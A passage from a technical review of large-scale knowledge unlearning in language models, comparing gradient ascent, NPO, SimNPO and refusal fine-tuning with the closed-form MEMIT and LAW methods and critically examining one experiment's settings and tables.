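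Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a stricter fit would work better. Their method EMMET requires the new values to match exactly, which is possible only if the keys are independent. The required inverse was often numerically unstable, so they added a small constant that relaxes the requirement. For 10,000 facts in GPT2-XL, some relaxation was unavoidable because at most 6,400 keys can be independent. EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically and damaged the model's other abilities to a similar degree. They think this is because each key is only an average over several contexts, so matching it exactly gains little when the fact appears in a real sentence.

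## How gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and refusal fine-tuning work

Gradient-based unlearning has no linear system to solve, so there is no matrix dimension beyond which an exact fit becomes impossible. It repeats one small operation as many times as the experimenter chooses:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Gradient ascent, NPO and refusal fine-tuning differ only in $L$. In the formulas below, $p(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before unlearning. For an answer of several tokens, each probability is the product of the token probabilities.

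### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$. Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$ instead, averaged over the forget set $F$:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p(y|x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent raises the loss on an answer in the hope of undoing the training that lowered it. But $\log p$, the log of the answer's probability, has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers $\log p$ by 2.3. Cutting it from one in ten billion to one in a hundred billion also lowers $\log p$ by 2.3, although the model would behave the same on that question before and after.

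Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the right token's probability $p$ falls. A model gives every next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a step acted on the scores directly, the right token's score would fall by $\eta(1-p)$, and the score of every other token $j$ would rise by $\eta p_j$. The right token's score would fall by $0.01\eta$ at $p = 0.99$ and by $0.999\eta$, about a hundred times as much, at $p = 0.001$. Ordinary training has the same factor $1-p$, but there it makes the updates smaller as the model learns, because $p$ approaches 1.

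Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute most of gradient ascent's damage to this mechanism. They used gradient ascent to remove 200 TOFU pairs from Llama-2-7B in about 60 steps and compared the gradients for forgetting with those for retained data. The harm to retained data was about as large as the forgetting effect and followed the same course, peaking between steps 20 and 40. Multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability weakened the push on forgotten tokens and greatly reduced the harm.

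*Negative Preference Optimization* reports the same collapse, with model utility soon dropping to zero and the output turning to gibberish. With 40 pairs to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, because the measure compares the model with one that never saw the forget set but still writes normal sentences.

Although the push in the score calculation levels off at $\eta$, *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that gradient ascent on the usual cross-entropy loss makes both the MLP weights and their gradients grow without bound. It proposes training small add-on matrices and passing their weights through a bounded function.

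The loss also doesn't specify which answer should replace the old one. Each alternative token's score rises by $\eta p_j$, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model toward equal probabilities for all next tokens, which gives training a definite end point.

### Retain-set terms

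The usual remedy for collapse is a second term that protects a retain set $R$. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on retain examples:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p(y|x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p(y|x)\right]$$

The KL version replaces the second term with $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. At each position in a retain text it equals

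$$\sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed.

Gradient difference trains the model on the retain texts, so the answers in those texts should be correct. The KL term keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, right or wrong, but it needs the original model's outputs, usually from a second copy in memory. Both need a retain set that represents what the model should keep. TOFU supplies one, but Maini and colleagues expect that finding one in practice will be a challenge of its own and suggest using data close in meaning to the forget set. They draw one random retain example for each forget example, so computation grows in proportion to the size of the forget set.

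The forgetting loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound, even with a retain term. At the start, the model still answers the retain questions well, so the retain term has almost no gradient and counteracts damage only after it has begun. Later, the forgetting term can grow until it outweighs the retain term. *Stable Forgetting* finds the same excessive weight growth with gradient difference.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, isolated the effect of the minus sign. They trained models on the retain loss plus or minus a multiple of the forget loss. At every multiple they tried, subtracting the forget loss moved the model further from its starting point and cost more utility. They therefore train the model to memorize the forget set better, then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

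$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{memorized}})$$

This avoids gradient ascent during training, though the experimenter still has to choose how large to make $\alpha$. In TOFU tests on Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.063 at $\alpha = 4$, then fell to 0.032 at $\alpha = 8$.

### Negative preference optimization

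NPO changes the forgetting term itself. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget-set answer as rejected and has no preferred one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

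$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

If the answer has become $e^k$ times less likely than it was, the weight equals $2/(1+e^{\beta k})$. The constant $\beta$ determines how soon it fades:

| Answer less likely by a factor of | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| $e^{5}$ (about 150) | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) | 0.54 | 0.013 |
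| $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| $e^{50}$ | 0.013 | practically 0 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 for longer and longer, and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

### How fast each method drifts from the starting model

*Negative Preference Optimization* includes a theorem on the difference in speed for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers. The forget set has $n$ examples, with $n \le d$. The inputs have bounded lengths and are almost at right angles to one another, with the inner product of any two at most a constant divided by $n$. Plain gradient descent runs for $t$ steps, with a learning rate of at most 1 for NPO.

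The theorem measures how far the scores on the forget examples have moved from their starting values:

$$D_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\right)^2}$$

Up to constants that bound it from both sides, this distance grows as

$$D_t^{\text{GA}} \sim \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad D_t^{\text{NPO}} \sim \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\right)$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the typical movement per example, which is $s = \eta t/n$ for gradient ascent and $\log(1+cs)$ for NPO. With all constants set to 1, gradient ascent has moved 10 units at $s = 10$ and NPO has moved 2.4. At $s = 1{,}000$, gradient ascent has moved 1,000 units and NPO 6.9. NPO keeps moving, but each further unit takes more steps than the one before.

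The assumption of nearly perpendicular inputs is the hardest to carry over to language models, because thousands of facts written as "X resides in Y" have much in common. The distance also covers only the forget examples, so the theorem does not show how much of the retained knowledge survives. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the TOFU experiments used AdamW, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and can partly undo a uniform fading of them.

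The same paper includes a small simulation that ran 2,000 steps on a simple classifier, with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. The error on retained data kept growing under gradient ascent, even with a retain term, but rose slowly and then stabilized under NPO with a retain term.

### Does NPO stop too early?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, argue that gradient ascent causes too much forgetting and NPO too little. When they used NPO to unlearn 200 TOFU pairs from Llama-2-7B, the average weight on those pairs dropped to nearly zero soon after the first pass through the data. The loss and the amount of forgetting changed little after that.

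For example, suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. If every token becomes $e$ times less likely, its probability falls to 0.36 and the whole answer becomes $e^{20}$ times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.24. But 0.36 may still be the highest probability at every position, and the model would then output the answer word for word. For a 50-token answer, the same change per token would cut the weight to 0.013.

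Wang, Han and colleagues measure what is left after unlearning with extraction strength. They feed the model the beginning of the reference answer and find the shortest beginning after which it completes the rest exactly. A score of 0.8 means that the first fifth of the answer is enough. NPO reduced the score from 0.77 to 0.09 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.50 on retained data. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero.

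Whether 0.09 is too much depends on the goal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues aim for full removal, and by that standard anything above zero is a failure. *Negative Preference Optimization* aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Such a model can still guess parts of the right answer. Yuan and colleagues found that answers from a model trained without the forget set had a ROUGE score of 0.41 against the true answers. A method that removes every trace of the answer therefore overshoots the second goal.

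Since one method forgot more and the other retained more, Wang, Han and colleagues mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original ones until it had recovered about 90% of its score on retained data. They then compared how much of the forget set each mixture could still complete:

| Method (Llama-2-7B) | 40 pairs | 200 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
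| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Gradient ascent with a tuned KL term left less of the targeted information than NPO at all three sizes, though only slightly less with 200 pairs. This weakens the common view that NPO made gradient ascent obsolete. Much of NPO's reported advantage may have come from comparing it with gradient ascent that had an untuned retain term. But the comparison also depends on using $\beta = 0.5$ for NPO, which makes the weight on its gradient fade much sooner than at 0.1.

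*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024), which shares three of NPO's four authors, traces NPO's problems to its comparison with the starting model. At the first step $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight is 1 for every example and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Later, the weight depends only on the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability. A well-memorized answer that falls from 0.9 to 0.09 gets the same weight as a barely known one that falls from 0.01 to 0.001, although only the first needs more unlearning. On 200 TOFU pairs, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers, which the paper describes as harder to unlearn, and 0.81 for the longer half.

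Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the starting model and adjusts for the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens. In its default form the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+p^{\,\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

and the gradient weight is

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2p^{\,\beta/|y|}}{1+p^{\,\beta/|y|}}$$

$p^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the second fraction is 0.53 when this mean is 0.36 and 0.02 when it is 0.01, regardless of the answer's length. The push therefore lasts as long as the answer's tokens remain likely, which partly addresses the objection that NPO stops too early. The factor $1/|y|$ makes the push stronger for short answers.

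On the 200 pairs, forget quality was 0.79 with NPO and 0.99 with SimNPO, while model utility was almost the same (0.57 and 0.58). On the news part of MUSE, the model's recall of the targeted content was 62.9 before unlearning, 56.9 after NPO and 44.8 after SimNPO, compared with 33.3 for a retrained model. Recall of retained content fell from 54.3 to 37.6 with NPO and 39.7 with SimNPO. NPO removed too little of the targeted content and still considerably reduced recall of the rest, so incomplete forgetting does not show that a method has preserved retained content.

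### Refusal fine-tuning

Gradient ascent and NPO leave the new answer open, and it may be an invention. Even the TOFU model trained without the forget set made things up. GPT-4o judged its answers to be hallucinations for 74% of the forget-set questions in Yuan and colleagues' test. Refusal fine-tuning avoids this by specifying the reply. The plain version is ordinary training on the forget-set questions with new answers:

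$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p(r|x)\right]$$

For each question, $r$ is one of 100 refusals such as "I don't know". The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes likely.

The refusal fine-tuning loss does not include the old answer. Suppose the training question is "Where does James Gobbo live?" and the old answer was "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". A training step makes "I" more likely as the first word, which makes "James" less likely. But the model never trains on what follows "James Gobbo resides in", so if a user supplies those words, "Toorak" may still come next. The extraction-strength results fit this explanation. With 400 pairs, the score was 0.83 before refusal fine-tuning and still 0.74 after it. Mixing in the original weights explains some of the high remaining score, but the score for gradient difference fell to 0.10 under the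 same treatment.

The preference version uses the full DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(r|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r|x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step now raises the refusal's probability and lowers the old answer's, with the same weight for both. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If a refusal starts with a probability of $e^{-30}$ and becomes almost certain, the first term alone reaches 3 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This removes most of the push on the old answer, even if its later tokens are as likely as before once the answer has begun.

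Maini and colleagues found the DPO loss unstable, so they used plain training on refusals but still called it preference optimization. Both versions can also make the model refuse questions it should answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports "I don't know" replies to commonsense questions, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* says the DPO version tends to refuse retain-set questions. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain terms do not prevent this, and they add a loss that preserves the original answers.

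A model that writes out its reasoning before answering needs training on the reasoning too. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared three kinds of refusal in such models. On the smallest forget set, a flat refusal inside the reasoning averaged 0.48 across forgetting and utility measures, a refusal only in the final answer 0.56, and reasoning that leads plausibly to uncertainty 0.60. According to the paper, the last kind scored highest because it blocks reasoning from which the model could reconstruct the fact.

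In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for where in a model these methods make their changes. They used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten well-known concepts in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time. Restoring the MLP output matrices recovered less than 0.1% of the original behavior on questions about the concepts. Restoring the vectors that enter those matrices in the last few layers recovered 80% or more.

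They conclude that training changed how the model retrieves its knowledge but left the knowledge itself in place. The first result is good evidence that the output matrices hardly changed in any way that matters. The second is weaker, because the restored vectors come from the original model's processing of the question and may contain the answer.

### What changes as the forget set grows

The number of updates grows in proportion to the size of the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* used batches of 32 and ten passes through the data, which is about 13 updates for 40 pairs and 125 for 400. With the same settings, unlearning the 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts that GPT-J knows would take about 12,600 updates.

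More steps also mean more interference with retained data. Suppose each fact's gradient has a part common to all facts, such as the part due to a shared sentence pattern, and a part of its own at right angles to the others. If the gradients stay constant, a pass through 100 times as many facts moves the weights 100 times as far in the common direction, but only ten times as far through the separate parts combined. As the forget set grows, the common part therefore makes up more of the total change, and it is also the part most likely to be shared with the retain set.

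If $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget and retain sets, one step of gradient difference changes the retain loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\, g_R\cdot g_F - \eta\lambda\,\|g_R\|^2$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is positive and forgetting harms performance on the retained data. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this dot product determines the minimum loss in retained performance for a given amount of forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) applies a similar idea to single tokens. In "James Gobbo resides in Toorak", the model can forget "Toorak" with little other damage, but suppressing "resides in" would damage its sentences about everyone else. The method learns which tokens it can safely target.

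Which authors a forget set contains evidently matters, as well as its size. Wang, Han and colleagues found 200 pairs harder to unlearn than either 40 or 400. In the Llama-2-7B results above, this holds for gradient ascent and gradient difference, but gradient ascent and NPO with the KL term both left more of the 400 pairs than of the 200. A range of 40 to 400 pairs is also too narrow to reveal much about unlearning thousands.

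Results depend on the settings at every forget-set size. With gradient difference on 200 pairs, extraction strength after mixing was 0.44 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.09 at $\lambda = 4$ and 0.74 at $\lambda = 100$. For 400 pairs, the best $\lambda$ was 2. NPO needed a retain weight of 5 to forget half of TOFU and 12 to forget nine tenths. The learning rate can also reverse a ranking. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared gradient ascent with a KL term against RMU on a model that handles images and text. RMU scrambles the model's internal states for forget-set text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better and the KL method seemed useless, but at 0.00005 the KL method did better by a wide margin.

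The stopping point is just as hard to set in advance. *Negative Preference Optimization* found no pattern in when gradient ascent should stop. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tunes the learning rate for each method and tests the model every 25 steps. Testing that often would still miss the peak at the sixth step on 40 pairs. A longer run allows more tests, but it also gives an unbounded loss far more steps in which to do damage. Reusing settings from a small trial isn't safe either. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another, and that the repeated tuning accounts for a substantial part of the practical cost.

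## The direct comparison on tens of thousands of facts

The largest test of both approaches on the same facts is the knowledge-washing experiment by Wang and colleagues. They deleted 26,896 Wiki-Latest facts from GPT2-XL and 40,182 from GPT-J, and ran the same comparison on the smaller zsRE and CounterFact sets. In the GPT-J run on Wiki-Latest, MEMIT left about a quarter of the facts in place and LAW about a seventh, and the model worked nearly as well as before. Every gradient-based method left far fewer facts but did serious to total damage to the model.

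### The competing methods

LAW had six competitors:

- MEMIT runs on its own, without LAW's later optimization.
- FT, or fine-tuning to end-of-text, trains the model on the factual sentences with the end-of-text marker in place of the answer.
- ME-FT trains toward the same marker but computes the loss only on the answer. It also mixes irrelevant sentences into the training data.
- FT-UL is plain gradient ascent on the full sentences.
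- SeUL is gradient ascent on the answer words only.
- WOH, short for "Who is Harry Potter", first trains a second model to know the forget set better, then trains the original model to diverge from it.

On GPT-J, Wang and colleagues ran the gradient-based methods with LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Results on Wiki-Latest

The task average in this table covers LAMBADA, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions). Perplexity is measured on LAMBADA.

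| Method | GPT2-XL: residual accuracy | GPT2-XL: task average | GPT-J: residual accuracy | GPT-J: facts left | GPT-J: task average | GPT-J: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before deletion | 100% | 0.511 | 100% | 40,182 | 0.656 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 29.7% | 0.503 | 25.4% | 10,190 | 0.644 | 4.3 |
| LAW | 19.3% | 0.483 | 13.9% | 5,565 | 0.639 | 4.8 |
| FT | 4.5% | 0.331 | 1.6% | 639 | 0.487 | 13.0 |
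| ME-FT | 0.0% | 0.198 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.172 | over 10 billion |
| FT-UL | 0.0% | 0.168 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.167 | over 10 billion |
| SeUL | 0.0% | 0.165 | 0.04% | 16 | 0.170 | over 10 billion |
| WOH | 46.7% | 0.291 | 0.09% | 36 | 0.173 | over 10 billion |

FT-UL, SeUL and ME-FT destroyed both models, so their near-zero residual accuracy doesn't show that they deleted the facts selectively. WOH also destroyed GPT-J. It did even worse on GPT2-XL, where it left almost half the facts in place and still ruined the model's predictions, raising perplexity from 10.6 to 254.

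FT on GPT-J is the only gradient-based result that needs careful interpretation. It left only 639 facts in the model, which did not collapse. But the model's task average of 0.487 and perplexity of 13.0 are both slightly worse than those of the untouched GPT2-XL, which is a quarter of GPT-J's size. Someone who needed the facts removed regardless of the damage to the model might accept that, though using a smaller model would be simpler.

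MEMIT's linear solve accounts for most of the facts LAW deletes. On GPT-J, MEMIT removed about 30,000 facts, and LAW removed about 4,600 more. LAW also did more damage, lowering the task average on GPT2-XL by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 for MEMIT. Since MEMIT also deletes more when its preservation weight $\lambda$ is smaller, a fair comparison would lower $\lambda$ until MEMIT did as much damage as LAW and then count the facts that remain. Wang and colleagues report one $\lambda$ per model and fact set, so it is unclear how much of LAW's lead would remain.

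Their sample outputs from GPT2-XL illustrate what the scores mean. One Wiki-Latest prompt asked what language Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes, and the right answer was Portuguese. The model answered "English" after MEMIT and "iban chat" after LAW, and it repeated "synonymous" after SeUL. All three count as successful deletions. The nonsense answer after LAW does not mean the model had collapsed, because its perplexity on ordinary text stayed close to normal. Residual accuracy alone cannot distinguish a working model that gives a nonsense answer from a collapsed one.

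### Results on the smaller sets

On zsRE and CounterFact, the gradient-based methods look less hopeless. Each cell gives residual accuracy, then the task average:

| Method | GPT2-XL, zsRE (1,212 facts) | GPT2-XL, CounterFact (3,680) | GPT-J, zsRE (1,951) | GPT-J, CounterFact (5,702) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MEMIT | 4.6% / 0.513 | 19.3% / 0.498 | 5.5% / 0.657 | 20.6% / 0.650 |
| LAW | 0.5% / 0.511 | 10.9% / 0.489 | 0.0% or 4.5% / 0.647 | 3.1% or 8.6% / 0.639 |
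| FT | 42.1% / 0.505 | 17.8% / 0.503 | 61.8% / 0.659 | 40.0% / 0.654 |
| ME-FT | 50.9% / 0.480 | 18.0% / 0.359 | 7.5% / 0.587 | 21.4% / 0.511 |
| FT-UL | 0.0% / 0.240 | 0.0% / 0.176 | 0.0% / 0.170 | 0.0% / 0.171 |
| SeUL | 9.6% / 0.491 | 0.0% / 0.356 | 74.2% / 0.651 | 53.9% / 0.665 |
| WOH | 51.8% / 0.499 | 59.8% / 0.476 | 69.3% / 0.652 | 54.0% / 0.654 |

LAW has two values for GPT-J because the paper's tables disagree.

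On CounterFact in GPT2-XL, FT left slightly fewer facts than MEMIT and had a slightly higher task average. SeUL left fewer than a tenth of the zsRE facts in GPT2-XL and lowered the task average by 2 points. So gradient-based training can delete one to four thousand facts without ruining the model, even with no retain term. The exception is FT-UL, which failed on every set.

As the forget set grows, residual accuracy rises under MEMIT and falls under the gradient-based methods, FT and SeUL. In GPT-J, MEMIT's residual accuracy rises from 5.5% on zsRE to 20.6% on CounterFact and 25.4% on Wiki-Latest. FT's falls from 61.8% to 40.0% and then to 1.6%, and SeUL's falls from 74.2% to 53.9% and then to almost nothing. The gradient-based methods make a fixed number of passes through the data, so GPT-J gets about 20 times as much training on Wiki-Latest as on zsRE. That is too little training on the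 small sets and too much on the large one. MEMIT avoids this problem by solving for all the facts at once, but with a larger set it has to fit more facts into the same matrices.

### Size or content?

MEMIT's residual accuracy rises with the size of the set, but the rise can't be attributed to size alone because the three sets also contain different facts in different formats. Deleting smaller samples of Wiki-Latest would have separated the effect of size from that of content, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

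The content of the facts appears to affect MEMIT's residual accuracy. From zsRE to CounterFact, the number of facts triples and residual accuracy roughly quadruples. From CounterFact to Wiki-Latest, the number of facts grows sevenfold, yet residual accuracy rises by only about half in GPT2-XL and a quarter in GPT-J. If the number of facts were the main cause, the larger increase should do more harm. Residual accuracy also doesn't rise sharply when the number of facts passes the key dimension. In GPT2-XL, the number of facts goes from 58% to 420% of that dimension between CounterFact and Wiki-Latest, and residual accuracy rises by ten points.

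One difference in content is how easy the answers are to guess. A CounterFact-style prompt such as "The mother tongue of David is" has only a few plausible answers, and a name like Yago Fernando da Silva is a strong clue to the person's language. A model that had lost the fact completely would still be right some of the time. Part of the 20% left on CounterFact may come from such guesses, but nobody measured how much.

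The prompt format may also favor LAW on zsRE. The one zsRE prompt among the sample outputs ends with "Answer:", and LAW takes its key from the last token of the prompt. If all zsRE prompts end that way, their keys are probably similar, so one change to the weights could disrupt most of the facts at once. That would help explain why LAW left only six zsRE facts in GPT2-XL but about 400 from CounterFact.

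As the sets grew, MEMIT's $\lambda$ also gave ordinary text less weight per deleted fact, which should make forgetting easier. Residual accuracy rose anyway, so the increase probably understates how much harder forgetting became.

### Damage outside the forget set

For a broader test of fluency, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on 1,000 samples from a collection of educational web pages. They report its natural logarithm:

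| Model and method | After zsRE | After CounterFact | After Wiki-Latest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL (2.66 before) | | | |
| MEMIT | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| LAW | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| SeUL | 2.69 | 10.82 | 96.95 |
| GPT-J (2.31 before) | | | |
| MEMIT | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| LAW | 2.32 | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| SeUL | 2.34 | 2.33 | 121.94 |

After the largest deletion, MEMIT had raised perplexity by about 6% in both models, and LAW by 9% in GPT2-XL and 12% in GPT-J. SeUL's score of 10.82 is what GPT2-XL would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its score of 96.95 on Wiki-Latest is far worse because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

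The evidence on unrelated facts is much weaker. Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia and scored its answers by QA-F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1. The score was 0.085 before any deletion. It was 0.075 after MEMIT deleted the Wiki-Latest facts, 0.074 after LAW deleted them, and 0.091 after MEMIT deleted the zsRE facts.

A rise of that size is presumably noise, and the falls are not much larger. The problem is the low starting score. If GPT2-XL knows about 8% of these facts, as it does in Wiki-Latest, the test contains only about 80 that it could lose. Known facts score about 0.37 on average, since extra words in the model's answer lower the score, so those 80 would contribute only 0.03 of the starting 0.085. Most of the score would come from wrong answers that share a word with the right one. A better test would have used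 the same filter as the forget set and checked only facts the model knew.

Prompts about neighboring subjects have the same weakness. On CounterFact, GPT2-XL scored 0.063 before deletion and 0.073 after LAW, while GPT-J fell from 0.067 to 0.058. Deletion is unlikely to have improved GPT2-XL's knowledge of neighboring subjects, and GPT-J's drop may be no more meaningful.

The models solved so few of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K before deletion that it is a weak test of whether they could still reason afterward. GPT-J solved 56 of 1,319 (4.2%), and GPT2-XL solved 2.0%. After the Wiki-Latest deletion, GPT-J solved 58 with MEMIT and 50 with LAW, a spread well within the sampling error.

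After deletion, the models mostly kept their ability to follow a passage, pick a sensible continuation and answer simple science questions, as measured by LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence that a model's knowledge and its reasoning can be separated, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. GSM8K is the only test that requires several steps of reasoning, and these models could not do it even before deletion. Only MEMIT and LAW were tested on GSM8K and unrelated facts, so these tests offer no comparison with gradient-based training.

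### How fair was the comparison?

The closed-form methods, MEMIT and LAW, had built-in protection because the sample of ordinary text used to compute $KK^{\top}$ serves much the same purpose as a retain set. The gradient-ascent methods, FT-UL and SeUL, had no retain term. Wang and colleagues object to retain terms because they usually require data from the specific tasks the developer wants to protect. But a retain term could have used ordinary Wikipedia text, which was good enough for MEMIT and doesn't require the developer to know those tasks.

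Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, describe retain sets as widely used, but how much difference one would have made here is hard to say. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model went through 300 deletion requests in sequence. Afterwards it took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%:

| Training method | MMLU | GSM8K |
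|---|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 47.3% | 27.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference | 41.0% | 20.0% |

Training on retain examples preserved most of the model's abilities, while the KL term made no difference. So a retain term might have prevented the collapse on Wiki-Latest. ME-FT gives some reason for doubt, since it collapsed even with irrelevant sentences in its training data.

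Tuning also favored MEMIT. Wang and colleagues chose its $\lambda$ separately for each model and fact set, and they report that the chosen values gave good deletion with little damage. ME-FT reused its CounterFact settings on Wiki-Latest. For a given model, FT-UL and SeUL kept the same learning rate and number of passes on every set, although Wiki-Latest is about 20 times the size of zsRE. The results cover only the end of each run. SeUL had deleted barely half of the CounterFact facts from GPT-J with the model intact, and it had destroyed the model by the end of Wiki-Latest. There may have been a usable stopping point earlier in that longer run, but it is unknown whether it would have matched LAW's 13.9%.

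The baselines also omit NPO, the most relevant alternative, which appeared in the same year. NPO's slower drift should help most on long runs like this one.

The experiment also leaves out refusal fine-tuning, which would have been an odd fit for GPT2-XL and GPT-J because neither is a chat model. The most similar method tested is FT, which also trains the model toward a fixed reply with an ordinary loss. FT's result on GPT-J suggests that this approach can delete tens of thousands of facts without total collapse, but that the damage is large without a retain term. Wang and colleagues propose that later training could teach a washed model to reply "I don't know" instead of making something up, but they did not try it.

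Given these gaps, the experiment shows only that MEMIT and LAW clearly beat unprotected gradient ascent with little tuning at 27,000 and 40,000 facts. They have not been compared at those sizes with the gradient-based methods that a careful developer would now use.

### Settings and tables that disagree

The main text gives one training pass for the gradient-based methods, "so that the model's reasoning ability can be maximally maintained", but the appendix lists five passes for FT, three for SeUL and, on GPT-J, five for FT-UL. If the appendix is right, FT-UL trained on the 40,182 facts five times with a loss that has no lower limit, so the collapse is not surprising. Wang and colleagues say they used five passes because LoRA usually needs longer training.

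The learning rates are also odd. With LoRA on GPT-J, FT used 0.0001, FT-UL used 0.00001 and SeUL used 0.000001. SeUL's very low rate may be why it left 74% of the zsRE facts in GPT-J but fewer than 10% in GPT2-XL, where it trained all the weights at the same rate. If so, these results are weak evidence of any difference between the two models.

A more serious problem is that LAW reports two different sets of residual accuracies for GPT-J. The main table gives 0.0% on zsRE and 3.1% on CounterFact, while the appendix gives 4.5% and 8.6%, the same values as an earlier version of the paper. These percentages correspond to 0 versus 89 facts on zsRE and 174 versus 493 on CounterFact. Yet the task averages in the main table and appendix agree to four decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if the results came from separately edited models. Perhaps someone updated the main table and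 forgot the appendix, but the paper does not explain the change.

LAW beats MEMIT on forgetting with either set of values. On zsRE, though, its lead is only one percentage point with the appendix's values, and its task average is a point lower. That would leave little reason to prefer LAW for a deletion of this size in GPT-J.

The Wiki-Latest table has an error too. LAW's three task scores on GPT-J are 0.657, 0.645 and 0.595, which average 0.632, not the printed 0.639. The printed figure matches the CounterFact average, so it was probably copied from there. With the corrected average, GPT-J loses 2.4 points under LAW instead of 1.7, twice the 1.2 it loses under MEMIT. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it means LAW's extra deletion comes with a larger loss of utility.

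The public code does not settle these questions. The commands printed in Ecosyste.ms' *Large Scale Washing* (2024), an entry in a directory of open-source software, use one settings file per model for all three fact sets, but the paper lists different values of $\lambda$ for those sets. The entry, dated October 2024, shows no change to the code since June of that year, so the code it describes predates the final tables.

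### Other models and later work

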